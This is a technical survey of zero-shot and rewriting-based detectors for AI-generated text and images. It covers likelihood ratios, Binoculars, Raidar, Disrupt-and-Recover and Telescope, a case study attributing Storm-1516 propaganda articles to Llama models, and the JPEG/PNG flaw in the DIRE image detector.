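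A software default could explain the score of 3. *subnet32-llm-detector*, a public script for generating detection data, sets truncation or temperature only when the user asks. Otherwise it uses the library's defaults, and Hugging Face's Transformers library has long defaulted to top-k sampling with k = 50. If Bao and colleagues generated their texts in the same way, this default would fully explain the score. Mitchell and colleagues report nearly identical log-likelihood results on the same models and datasets, so their texts may also have come from a truncated distribution, although they describe sampling from the full one.

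Human text averages near zero because training fits a base model's predictions to human writing. If the fit is good, human text is on average about as surprising as the model predicts, just as the model's own untruncated samples are. Fast-DetectGPT therefore mostly detects changes developers make to a model's distribution after that training, through alignment tuning, low temperatures or truncation. It would have little to detect in untruncated samples from a base model that imitated human writing perfectly.

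### Temperature and truncation

Bao and colleagues' tests with other settings are consistent with this. With the source model as scorer, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.992 for top-40 sampling, 0.996 for top-30 and 0.9995 at a temperature of 0.8. But none of these settings makes text less predictable than plain sampling.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tested a much wider range of decoding settings. They took 2,000 human texts of 11 kinds and had the base model Llama-3.2-3B write 37 counterparts to each, one per setting. They removed the prompts, then ran both detectors with Llama-3.2-3B and its chat version as the two models. The table shows some of their results, with AUROC in the last two columns.

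| Setting | Perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.3 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.942 | 0.992 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.873 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.369 | 0.020 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5.0 | 0.920 | 0.992 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 11.1 | 0.842 | 0.919 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.756 | 0.636 |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
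| Nucleus sampling, 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.890 | 0.973 |
| Repetition penalty, 1.05 | 108 | 0.444 | 0.071 |

Binoculars separated generated text from human text almost perfectly at temperature 0.9, but at 1.1 it almost always scored the human text as more likely to be generated. Dubois and colleagues give no AUROC for plain sampling at temperature 1, but a reversal between 0.9 and 1.1 is consistent with the toy calculation. Weaker truncation also made detection harder. Both detectors failed under even the mildest repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains.

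With an AUROC of 0.02, the scores still separate the two groups, but in the wrong order. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold could flag texts whose Binoculars scores are too high. Hans and colleagues found that random strings of tokens also score high on Binoculars, averaging about 1.35, while human text averages around 1. A second threshold would not help Fast-DetectGPT under the mild repetition penalty, because the human and machine scores overlap almost completely.

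Few people would publish text sampled at a temperature of 1.1 or higher, since much of it is nonsense. η-sampling is a more practical problem. It removes only very unlikely tokens and adjusts the cut-off to the entropy at each position. At its weakest setting, the generated texts had about as varied a vocabulary as the human ones, and the AUROC was 0.78 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.77 for Binoculars. Both scores are well below those on heavily truncated text.

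Training a classifier on many settings is one way around this. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on a mixture of all 37 settings, and it was at least 95% accurate on every one. But when they replaced the human test texts with news articles from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%.

### Binoculars: a ratio with two models

Binoculars uses a scoring model q and a second model r. Its numerator is log-perplexity, the average surprise of the passage's L tokens under q:

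S = −(1/L) Σⱼ log qⱼ(xⱼ).

Its denominator is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity:

X = −(1/L) Σⱼ Σᵥ rⱼ(v) log qⱼ(v).

This is the average surprise, measured by q, of tokens that r would choose in the same contexts. The Binoculars score is S/X. By default, r is the base model Falcon-7B and q is its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

Fast-DetectGPT can also use a separate sampling model. Its numerator is then L(X − S), which uses the same two quantities as Binoculars. With the same pair of models, the Binoculars score is below 1 exactly when the Fast-DetectGPT score is above 0. The two detectors can still rank texts differently, because Fast-DetectGPT divides the difference by σ and Binoculars divides S by X.

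The denominator should represent how surprising another model's choices are to q. Hans and colleagues reason that human choices will be more surprising than that, provided the two models are closer to each other than to a human writer. The cross-entropy X shows why similarity matters, since it has two parts:

X = average entropy of r + average KL(r‖q).

The KL divergence measures how much r's predictions differ from q's. A large divergence increases the denominator, which lowers every text's score. In the toy passage, q still gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A similar second model might give them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and a very different one 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

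| Times the writer picks each token | Ratio, r identical to q | Ratio, r similar | Ratio, r very different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 0.61 |

With the very different model, all three passages fall below 0.901. Lowering the threshold would not reliably fix this, because the two models will disagree more on some subjects than on others, and the score would again depend on the subject as well as the author. The two models must also share a tokenizer, because X compares their probabilities for the same tokens.

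The ratio also works with a single model. Hans and colleagues found that Falcon-7B in both roles performed almost as well as the default pair. When they paired Falcon-7B with copies of itself from successive stages of instruction tuning, detection improved almost steadily with more tuning.

Detection also tends to fail when the two models disagree. Across the decoding settings that Dubois and colleagues tested, Binoculars' AUROC had a correlation of −0.85 with the KL divergence between the base and chat models, and −0.91 with average entropy. They conclude that the detectors treat a large divergence as a sign of human writing. This seems inconsistent with the formula, in which more divergence raises the denominator and so makes a text look more machine-written. Incoherent text probably raises entropy, disagreement and surprise together, and raises surprise the most.

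### How well Binoculars works

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on news, creative writing and student essays, each with human texts and ChatGPT counterparts. It detected over 90% of the ChatGPT texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The next table compares its recall at that rate with that of its two components, all computed with Falcon.

| Dataset | Log-perplexity alone | Cross-perplexity alone | Binoculars |
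|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| News | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| Student essays | 78% | 25% | 98% |

Log-perplexity alone did fairly well, and the AUROCs of 0.99 or more show little of the difference between it and Binoculars. The largest gain was on news, where recall rose by 30 percentage points.

The false-positive rate of 0.01% is uncertain because the news dataset had only 2,500 human articles. At that size, 0.01% is a quarter of an article, which in practice means no false positives. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%. On creative writing and essays, recall was the same at 0.01% and 0.1%, which also suggests that the samples were too small to tell the two rates apart.

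The detector worked almost as well when prompts changed the style of the output. Hans and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-2-13B to write like Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic wording or to sound like a pirate. The pirate voice had the largest effect, raising the share of missed texts by only one percentage point.

Results for GPT-4 were less consistent. Binoculars detected 90% of the GPT-4 answers in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and responses. But when Hans and colleagues sent GPT-4 a sample of prompts from the collection in March 2024, Binoculars missed 75 of the 129 new answers, or 58%. It missed four of 129 answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The two GPT-4 tests used similar prompts, so a change in the model or its sampling settings is a plausible cause, but Hans and colleagues don't identify one. Binoculars also misclassifies some human texts as machine-generated,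 including memorised ones such as the US Constitution.

### Changing the reference

Both detectors depend on an estimate of how surprising machine text should be. Dubois and colleagues later tried a different estimate, replacing the scoring model's distribution with an average of its distributions under all 37 decoding settings. This slightly improved both detectors on most settings. For example, Binoculars' AUROC with top-1,000 sampling rose from 0.64 to 0.68. It helped little with text generated at temperatures above 1 or with a repetition penalty.

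Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, compare an aligned model directly with the base model it came from. Their score for a text y is

r(y) = log [π_aligned(y) / π_base(y)],

where each π is the probability that one of the models gives to the whole text. A high score means that alignment tuning made the text more probable.

The name comes from the theory of alignment tuning. Tuning on human feedback typically maximises a reward, minus a penalty with weight β for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, the best solution has the form

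π_aligned(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log [π_aligned(y)/π_base(y)] plus a constant. The two models together thus contain an implicit reward model, and nobody has to train a separate one. Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty, so the constant is the same for every text and they can drop it. The derivation holds exactly only if tuning reached the best solution, which real training is unlikely to do.

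The score also resembles the ideal likelihood ratio, with the base model used to approximate the distribution of human writing. This gives it an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT on text sampled at temperature 1. Suppose the base model gives the three toy tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the aligned model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Over 100 tokens, the expected score is +12 for text sampled from the aligned model and −17 for text sampled from the base model. The method can therefore detect the aligned model's text even without truncated sampling, but it will probably miss a base model's output.

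Liu and colleagues tested the method on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama-2-70B. Over a range of tasks, they averaged AUROC and F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. With the small Llama-3.2-1B models, the implicit reward score averaged 91.8 out of 100, compared with 87.7 for Binoculars and 77.5 for log-likelihood. With Gemma-2-2B it averaged 77.1, slightly below Binoculars at 77.8, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B only 69.7. The larger Llama-3.2-3B models did no better than the 1B models, averaging 91.1. The choice of model family therefore mattered more than the choice between implicit reward and Binoculars. All four generators date from 2023, so these results don't show how well the method detects text from current models.

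Another weakness is that the best threshold changes with the length of the text, because the score is a sum over tokens. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold on texts of one length and applied it to texts of other lengths, the Gemma-2 version averaged about 59 and Binoculars about 72. Dividing the score by the number of tokens, as Binoculars does with its log-perplexity, should remove much of this dependence.

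## Rewriting and recovery tests, and their use on a propaganda campaign

All the scores described so far need token probabilities from some model, but many commercial models return only text. Another group of detectors needs only that text. These detectors use a model to continue, reword or repair a passage, then measure how close the output is to the original. The reasoning is similar to DetectGPT's. A model should tend to reproduce wording that it would generate itself, and to replace more of the wording in a passage written by a person.

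### DNA-GPT: regenerating the ending

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DNA-GPT*, proposed cutting a passage in two, having a model continue the first part several times, and counting the word sequences that the new endings share with the real one. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes a cut at the midpoint. In *ExaGPT* (2025), which used DNA-GPT for comparison, the settings were a cut after 70% of the text and 10 new endings for closed models, and a midpoint cut and five endings for open ones. Guo and Yu (2023), in *AuthentiGPT*, give the score as

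BScore = (1/K) Σₖ Σₙ f(n) · |Gₙ(Yₖ) ∩ Gₙ(Y₀)| / (|Yₖ| · |Gₙ(Y₀)|).

Y₀ is the real ending, Yₖ is one of the K new endings, and |Yₖ| is its length. Gₙ is the set of n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in an ending, and f(n) is the weight for n-grams of that length. Suppose the real ending is "the results show a clear improvement over the baseline" and a new one is "the results show a modest gain over the baseline". The real ending has seven three-word sequences, and the new one shares three of them. The new ending has nine words, so the term for n = 3 is f(3) · 3/(9 · 7), or about 0.048 · f(3). A high total across the terms suggests that a model wrote the text.

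Two continuations by the same model share long sequences only if the model has few plausible tokens to choose from. If it has B equally likely tokens at each step (a branching factor of B), the probability that two continuations from the same point share their next four tokens is 1/B⁴. At a branching factor of 12, which Yang, Li and Holtzman sometimes found at the start of an answer before alignment tuning, this probability is about 1 in 20,000. At 1.2, the branching factor after tuning, it is about 48%. DNA-GPT should therefore work on tuned models and at low temperatures, and fail on text sampled more randomly. Dubois and colleagues found this pattern with the base model Llama-3.2-3B, where the results were poor except with heavy truncation or a low temperature.

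A further problem is that a teacher or editor rarely has the original prompt, which the regenerating model receives in *ExaGPT*. *D&R* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DNA-GPT on machine paraphrases of human texts, where the rest of the text is hard to predict from the opening. DNA-GPT's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92 for GPT-2 but averaged 0.49, about chance, for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3.

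Each passage requires K model calls. Yang and colleagues call the method training-free, but Guo and Yu object that choosing a threshold still takes labelled examples.

Guo and Yu's own detector, AuthentiGPT, damages the text more lightly. It masks 8% of the words at random, has GPT-3.5-Turbo fill the gaps, and compares the result with the original by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It repeats this 10 times and averages the similarities, so each passage takes 10 calls to the model. The idea came from image research, in which detectors add noise to a picture and measure how well a diffusion model removes it.

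AuthentiGPT had an AUROC of 0.918 on biomedical questions and answers, compared with 0.906 for Originality.AI, a commercial detector. AuthentiGPT recognised 90% of the new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote, but only 53% of those in which GPT-4 had reworded human text. It misclassified 14% of the human pairs. The test had only 80 human pairs, so a gap of 0.012 in AUROC is too small to rank the two detectors.

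### Raidar: counting the edits

*Raidar* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite whole passages, using instructions such as "Refine this for me please", and measured how much the text changed. Revise, an earlier detector that *TSM-Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline, works on the same principle.

The measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Mao and colleagues convert it into a similarity between the passage x and its rewrite s:

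similarity(x, s) = 1 − Levenshtein(x, s) / max(|x|, |s|),

where |x| and |s| are the lengths in characters. Changing "a cup of tea" to "a mug of tea" takes two substitutions in 12 characters, so the similarity is 0.83. For reviews and abstracts they used seven different instructions, which means seven calls per passage. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then combines the similarities with counts of shared word sequences.

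Mao and colleagues also tried two variants. One reverses the meaning of the passage, rewrites it, reverses it again and compares the result with a direct rewrite:

D(F(T⁻¹, F(p, F(T, x))), F(p, x)).

F(p, x) is the model's output for instruction p and text x, T and T⁻¹ are the instructions that change the text and reverse the change, and D is the edit measure. This variant takes four calls for each pair of instructions. The other variant repeats one rewriting instruction several times and adds up the differences among the outputs, without using the original text. Neither variant was consistently better than the plain rewrite.

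*Raidar* proposes that models change machine text less because they treat it as high-quality. Three human readers compared 20 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, and preferred the machine's text in 53% of comparisons for restaurant and shop reviews but only 27% for scientific abstracts. GPT-3.5 still edited the machine-written abstracts less than the human-written ones. Familiar wording is a simpler explanation than quality, and the one that fits the likelihood scores.

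Mao and colleagues report F1, which can be fairly high even for a useless detector. If half the texts are machine-written, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7. The second column below gives the F1 of such a detector on each dataset, calculated from the numbers of human and machine texts and assuming the test sets had the same proportions. Ghostbuster is a classifier that uses token probabilities from several language models.

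| Kind of text | Flagging everything | Ghostbuster | Raidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 56.8 | 52.0 | 60.3 |
| Creative writing | 59.9 | 41.1 | 62.9 |
| Student essays | 55.1 | 42.4 | 64.8 |
| Code | 66.7 | 66.0 | 95.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 71.5 | 87.8 |
| Paper abstracts | 66.7 | 76.8 | 81.9 |

Raidar did well on code, reviews and abstracts. On news and creative writing it scored only three or four points higher than a detector that flags everything, though still far higher than Ghostbuster. The passages were short, with a median of 38 words for human news, which made the task hard for any detector.

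The good results on reviews and abstracts may be partly due to how Mao and colleagues generated the machine texts. They told GPT-3.5 to write a "very short and concise" review and a "short concise" abstract, and one of the seven rewriting instructions was to make the text concise. A text that is already concise needs fewer cuts, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### A threshold that moves between subjects

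When Mao and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of writing and tested it on another, F1 fell to 56.5 on news, 55.5 on creative writing and 52.8 on essays. Flagging every text as machine-generated would have scored higher on all three. In *Learning to Rewrite*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the similarity threshold. Models edit some kinds of text more than others, so a level of similarity that indicates a machine wrote a product review may be normal for human writing about the environment.

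Their solution was to train the rewriter itself, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, to change human text more and machine text less. Edit distance has no gradient to train on, so they used the model's loss on the original text as a stand-in. For each text x, training minimises

y · L(x), with y = 1 for machine text and y = −1 for human text.

L(x) is the loss, or negative log-likelihood. The training therefore makes machine text more probable under the rewriter and human text less probable, which widens the gap that likelihood detectors measure. Without a limit, the model could keep raising its loss on human text until its rewrites became useless. Li and colleagues prevent this by setting a boundary t and skipping any text whose loss is already on the correct side.

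The tests covered 21 subjects, from finance to religion, and used human paragraphs and counterparts written by four models. With training, the rewriter's average AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.901, and the standard deviation of the best thresholds across subjects fell from 0.75 to 0.44. On code, training raised the AUROC from 0.38, which is worse than chance, to 0.84.

Training the rewriter helped less reliably on other data. On M4, a benchmark with different subjects and generators, the trained rewriter's AUROC was 0.656, below the untrained one's 0.693. A version with about a quarter as many trainable parameters reached 0.740 there and 0.832 on the original subjects. Li and colleagues compared several sizes on M4, so 0.740 may be slightly optimistic. An ordinary classifier built on the same Llama model scored 0.977 on the original subjects but only 0.143 on M4. Training the rewriter seems to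 help if it changes the model only a little, but it doesn't give a threshold that works everywhere. The method is also still slow, taking 13.5 seconds for a 120-word text.

### Disrupt-and-Recover: restoring the word order

Disrupt-and-Recover (D&R) needs only one model call. Sun and colleagues split the passage at its punctuation marks and shuffle the words within each chunk, leaving the chunks in order. A model (DeepSeek-v3 in the main tests) then has to restore the original word order without adding or removing words. A small classifier uses three measures of how well the model succeeded to decide whether the passage is model-generated.

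The first measure, BERTScore, compares the tokens of the two versions by their embeddings. P is the average, over the tokens of the restored text, of each token's highest cosine similarity to any token of the original. R is the same average with the two texts exchanged, and the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

This F1 measures the similarity of two texts, not the accuracy of a detector. The other two measures are rank correlations for word order. If ℓ words appear in both versions, and word k has position rₖ in the original and sₖ in the restored text, then

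τ = (C − D) / [ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2] and ρ = 1 − 6 Σₖ (rₖ − sₖ)² / [ℓ(ℓ² − 1)].

C counts the pairs of words in the same order in both versions, and D counts the pairs in opposite orders. If the original is "I walked home slowly" and the model restores it as "I slowly walked home", four of the six pairs keep their order and two are reversed, so τ is 0.33. The squared differences in position add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4. For texts with repeated words, Sun and colleagues suggest matching words by the longest common subsequence. That can't be the whole procedure, because a common subsequence has the same word order in both texts, so both correlations would always equal one.

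Sun and colleagues assume that a model's restorations cluster more tightly around the original text when a machine wrote it, which they call posterior concentration. They prove that concentration leads to high similarity. Their theorem about the resulting gap in similarity assumes that human and machine text differ in concentration, so it doesn't explain why machine text should be more concentrated.

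A comparison with DetectGPT gives a possible reason. A ten-word chunk of different words has 3,628,800 possible orders, and only a few make sense. Suppose the model picked an order with a probability proportional to the likelihood it gives the resulting text. It would then restore the original with probability

P(x) / Σ P(x′),

where the sum runs over all the orders x′. This compares a passage with altered versions of itself, as DetectGPT does, except that the alterations are shuffles and the detector never sees a probability. A chat model following an instruction won't sample in exactly this way. But if it leans towards the orders it finds likely, its own habits of phrasing should make machine text easier to restore. Memorised human text should cause errors here too, since the model could restore it word for word.

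Detection accuracy depends heavily on how the text is shuffled. Shuffling the words of the whole passage reduced the average AUROC from 0.960 to 0.556, because the model could restore neither human nor machine text. Shuffling only the order of the chunks reduced it to 0.742, because both kinds of text were easy to restore.

For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues had six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, paraphrase human texts to create the machine-generated ones. Raidar and D&R both used DeepSeek-v3.

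| | Fast-DetectGPT | Raidar | D&R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, four longer datasets | 0.669 | 0.877 | 0.960 |
| AUROC, three shorter datasets | 0.656 | 0.725 | 0.869 |
| Calls per text | – | about 5 | 1 |
| Seconds per text | – | 15 | 2 |
| Cost per 1,000 texts | – | $5 | $0.20 |

Sun and colleagues describe these "longer" datasets as averaging more than 800 words, but one consists of five-sentence stories and another of paper abstracts, so the label may not fit them all.

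At a 1% false-positive rate, D&R caught between 75% and 91% of the longer machine texts from the four newer source models, but only 48% to 58% of the shorter ones. On short how-to guides, its AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-4.1. Raidar's average AUROC fell from 0.971 when DeepSeek-v3 had also written the texts to 0.879 for other source models, while D&R's fell only from 0.979 to 0.960. D&R also worked with a much smaller recovery model, Mistral-7B, reaching an AUROC of 0.936 on the newer source models.

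These results, from its developers' own tests, make D&R the strongest of the text-only methods here and the one that needs the least computation. Sun and colleagues call it zero-shot, but its classifier learns from labelled human and machine texts, so it could be less reliable on unfamiliar subjects, as Raidar is. On RAID, a separate public benchmark, its AUROC on unaltered text was 0.874.

### BiScope and Telescope: looking back one token

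Two other detectors test whether a model can recover a token it has just read. They need token probabilities, though any open model can supply them. Ordinary likelihood methods look up the next token, xᵢ₊₁, in the distribution pᵢ that a model produces after reading x₁ to xᵢ. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *BiScope*, also look up xᵢ, the token at the end of the text so far. This gives a forward and a backward loss at each position:

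forward loss = −log pᵢ(xᵢ₊₁), backward loss = −log pᵢ(xᵢ).

A classifier trained on statistics of both losses then labels the text as human or machine. Guo and colleagues report an average F1 above 0.95 on text and code from five commercial models. According to *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), the backward association tends to be weaker in machine text. In a later comparison in *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), BiScope had an AUROC of 0.936 on direct model output, but 0.68 to 0.72 on paraphrased, perturbed or mixed text.

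Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope*, drop the forward loss and the classifier. Their score is the average backward loss,

−(1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ),

where L is the number of tokens. It measures how unlikely the model is to repeat the token it has just read, and a text counts as machine-written if the score is *above* a threshold. If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.001 of appearing again straight after "a cup of tea", that token contributes 6.9. At a probability of 0.0001 it contributes 9.2. Unlike in the rewriting tests, the machine's tokens are the harder ones to recover.

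Nassif and Cooper hypothesize that language models learn a simple rule about repetition early in training and never fully unlearn it, so their output still reflects it. In the training runs they examined, the Telescope score of the model's output rose sharply at the start and then levelled off. Highly predictable text may also tend to score high, because a model that assigns nearly all its probability to one next token has little left for any other, including a repetition.

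Averaged over 12 scoring models, Telescope's AUROC on GPT-4o's creative writing was 0.993, compared with 0.913 for Binoculars and 0.923 for perplexity. Telescope did worse than both on news written by ChatGPT, with 0.905 against their roughly 0.988. Its AUROC was 0.9998 on GPT-4o mini's rewrites of English by non-native speakers, though a figure that close to perfect may partly reflect something simple, such as corrected spelling. Telescope takes one pass through one model, so it uses about as much compute as plain log-likelihood.

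### Naming the model: the Counter Turing Test

If a model edits its own text least, comparing the edits of several models might identify the author. The Counter Turing Test, a competition in which teams worked on the same data, used this idea as its baseline. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as 73,193 texts, consisting of New York Times articles and counterparts written by six models. The baseline had all six models rewrite each text, and classified the text as human if every rewrite's edit distance from the original was above a threshold. To name the author, it chose the model whose rewrite had the smallest edit distance.

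With a threshold tuned for F1, the baseline scored 0.84 on separating human from machine text and 0.086 on identifying the model that wrote it. The leaderboard version used a different threshold and scored 0.53 and 0.050, respectively.

Even the 0.84 is only a little better than the score from labelling every text as machine-written. If each article has one counterpart from each model, six-sevenths of the texts are machine-written, and that labelling gives a weighted F1 of about 0.79. For naming the model, a random choice among six equally common models would score about 0.17, and always giving the same name would score about 0.05. The baseline's results are close to 0.05, which suggests it attributed most texts to one or two models. Some models probably edit every text lightly, including text they didn't write, so the smallest edit distance mostly identifies the model that edits least.

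The winning team used fine-tuned classifiers and scored 1.00 and 0.95 on test texts from the same collection as the training data. Judging each model against how much it usually edits can improve the rewriting test. This requires human texts for comparison, and researchers took that approach with a real influence campaign.

### The Storm-1516 articles

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that spreads false or slanted stories, largely through CopyCop, a network of websites made to look like news outlets. In 2025 reports, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a threat research team, both concluded that the operators used AI to write articles. Insikt Group also named the Llama 3 family and listed three models as the most likely candidates: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of Llama-3-8B, Dolphin and Lexi, that other developers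 had modified to stop refusing requests.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested this attribution with Raidar. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the campaign's websites. For comparison, they took 2,385 articles from the same twelve months from SIPA Ouest-France, a large French press group, choosing sources that covered similar topics. The three suspected models and four others (Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and the Mistral-based Zephyr) then rewrote every article under seven French instructions, including "Polish this text in French" and a request for a more concise version. This produced about 35,000 rewrites per model and took 668 hours of computing on data-centre GPUs.

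For each article and rewriter, Icard and colleagues averaged the Levenshtein similarity over the seven rewrites. If one of the suspected models wrote the campaign's articles, it should change them less than it changes the press articles. The test compares two sets of texts rewritten by the same model, so a model that makes few changes to any text has no advantage. This avoids the main flaw of the Counter Turing Test baseline.

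| Rewriter | Suspected | Which articles it edited less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | Campaign |
| Dolphin | Yes | Campaign |
| Lexi | Yes | Campaign |
| Mistral | No | Campaign, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr | No | Campaign |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma | No | Press |

All three Llama models passed the test, which is some evidence for Insikt Group's attribution because they could have failed. But a model outside the list of suspects produced the largest gap. Icard and colleagues conclude that the results support the attribution and also suggest that Mistral models may have been involved. Alternatively, Llama and Mistral models may write similarly enough that each would pass the test on the other's text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it gives no reason to prefer Llama to Mistral.

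The differences are also small. The overall difference between the two sets of articles has a partial eta squared of .022, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores not explained by other factors in the analysis. For two groups of similar size, this is a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of about 0.58 if the scores were normally distributed. The p-value is around 10⁻²⁵, but with 5,000 articles even a small difference is highly statistically significant. These figures describe the average over all seven rewriters, including Gemma, whose result was reversed, so the gap for Mistral alone must be larger. The average score would still be nearly useless for judging a single article.

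Gemma's result is harder to explain than Icard and colleagues allow. They regard it and Qwen's result as consistent with neither model being a suspect. However, Raidar is supposed to work across models. Mao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to detect text by Llama 2, and in Sun and colleagues' tests Raidar had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the rewriter and the source model differed. Gemma should therefore have edited the campaign's articles somewhat less than the press articles, even if it wrote none of them. It edited them significantly more, so something other than machine authorship must be affecting the scores.

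There are several possible explanations, because the two sets differ in more than authorship. The press articles come from established newsrooms, and the campaign's come from propaganda sites. The press articles contain quotations in 32% of their sentences, compared with 11% for the campaign's, and they are typically longer and less opinionated. Each of these differences could affect how much a model edits. For example, some models might leave quotations alone, while others might turn them into reported speech. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of human or machine authorship from the effects of the outlet's type and intent.

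To separate some of these causes, each candidate model could turn a sample of the press articles into propaganda, and all seven could then rewrite the results. This would show how large a gap Llama's text produces when Llama rewrites it and when Mistral does, and whether Gemma still edits machine text more when the underlying articles are the same.

### Instructions left in the articles

The best evidence of machine authorship in the Storm-1516 case came from reading the articles. One begins with a model-generated checklist, in English, showing compliance with ten instructions. The instructions included rewriting a source article in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents, and writing positively about Putin. A human-written news story is unlikely to begin with such a list.

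Icard and colleagues used another model, from the Qwen family, to search all the articles for similar traces. It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the total, spread across 50 of the 84 websites. Of these, 115 contained the generating model's comments about its task or source text, such as a note that the original article didn't mention Macron. Another 81 contained an invented identity for the model, typically that of an expert with over 30 years of experience, though most of these came from a single website. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

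Stray English is weak evidence, because a phrase such as "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email" could come from a website template. Comments on the task are much stronger evidence. Icard and colleagues didn't check the search against human annotations, so the counts are approximate. An article without a trace may still be machine-written. Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. This repetition is consistent with automated production, but people could also have produced it by copying and pasting.

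The checklist also helps explain why the rewriting gap was so small. Its first steps are to extract an existing article and rewrite it in French, so articles made this way may have kept some of the phrasing and structure of the source, which was often written by a human journalist. AuthentiGPT had the same difficulty with GPT-4's rewrites of human answers and missed about half of them.

The leaked text that Icard and colleagues report shows that the campaign used a language model, but none of it contains the model's name. The case for Llama 3 still depends on Insikt Group's investigation and on a rewriting test that Mistral passed by a wider margin.

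## Reconstruction error in AI-generated images

The image counterpart of a rewriting test has a model rebuild an image and measures how far the result is from the original. The distance should be smaller for generated images than for photographs.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, does this with a compressed version of the image called a latent. It uses an autoencoder, which has an encoder that turns images into latents and a decoder that turns latents into images.

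### DIRE: turning an image into noise and back

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Run the generation process backwards for 20 steps, so that the image gradually turns into noise.
2. Run it forwards again from that noise, which gives a rebuilt image.
3. Subtract the rebuilt image from the original, pixel by pixel, and drop the minus signs.
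4. Give the resulting difference image to a classifier trained on labelled photographs and generated images.

Steps 1 to 3 compute the diffusion reconstruction error,

DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|,

where I is the backward run and R the forward run. Because of step 4, DIRE isn't a zero-shot detector.

Wang and colleagues reason that the rebuilt image always belongs to the model's own distribution. A generated image already belongs to it and should change little, while a photograph has to change more. But both runs are deterministic, and with infinitely small steps they would cancel out and return even a photograph unchanged. The error must therefore come from taking only 20 coarse steps. It may well be larger for photographs, but the argument about distributions doesn't explain why.

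Wang and colleagues first tested DIRE on DiffusionForensics, a dataset they built from photographs and the output of eight diffusion models. They used ADM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, both to make the generated training images and to rebuild every image. On pictures of bedrooms, DIRE's accuracy averaged 99.9% over the eight generators, compared with 91.6% for the best of three older detectors that they retrained on the same images.

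DIRE also scored 99.9% on images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, which makes an image in one pass without removing noise. The classifier wasn't trained on such images, and it isn't obvious why ADM should rebuild them well.

### JPEG and PNG files

In *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) ran the published DIRE classifier on their own images and found that it did no better than chance. It labelled almost everything, including the photographs, as generated.

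The cause was probably a mismatch in file formats in the published data. The difference images for photographs were JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression, while those for generated images were lossless PNGs. The DIRE code apparently saved each difference image in the same format as its source picture, and the photographs were JPEGs.

Two experiments confirmed that file format mattered. In the first, Ricker and colleagues converted the generated images' difference files to JPEG, at the same quality as the real images' files, and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 50% because the classifier now classified nearly every image as real. In the second, they took 1,000 difference images, all from generated bedrooms, and labelled half of them as real. With every file in PNG format, accuracy was 50%, as expected by chance. When they converted the "real" half to JPEG, accuracy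 rose to at least 99.7%.

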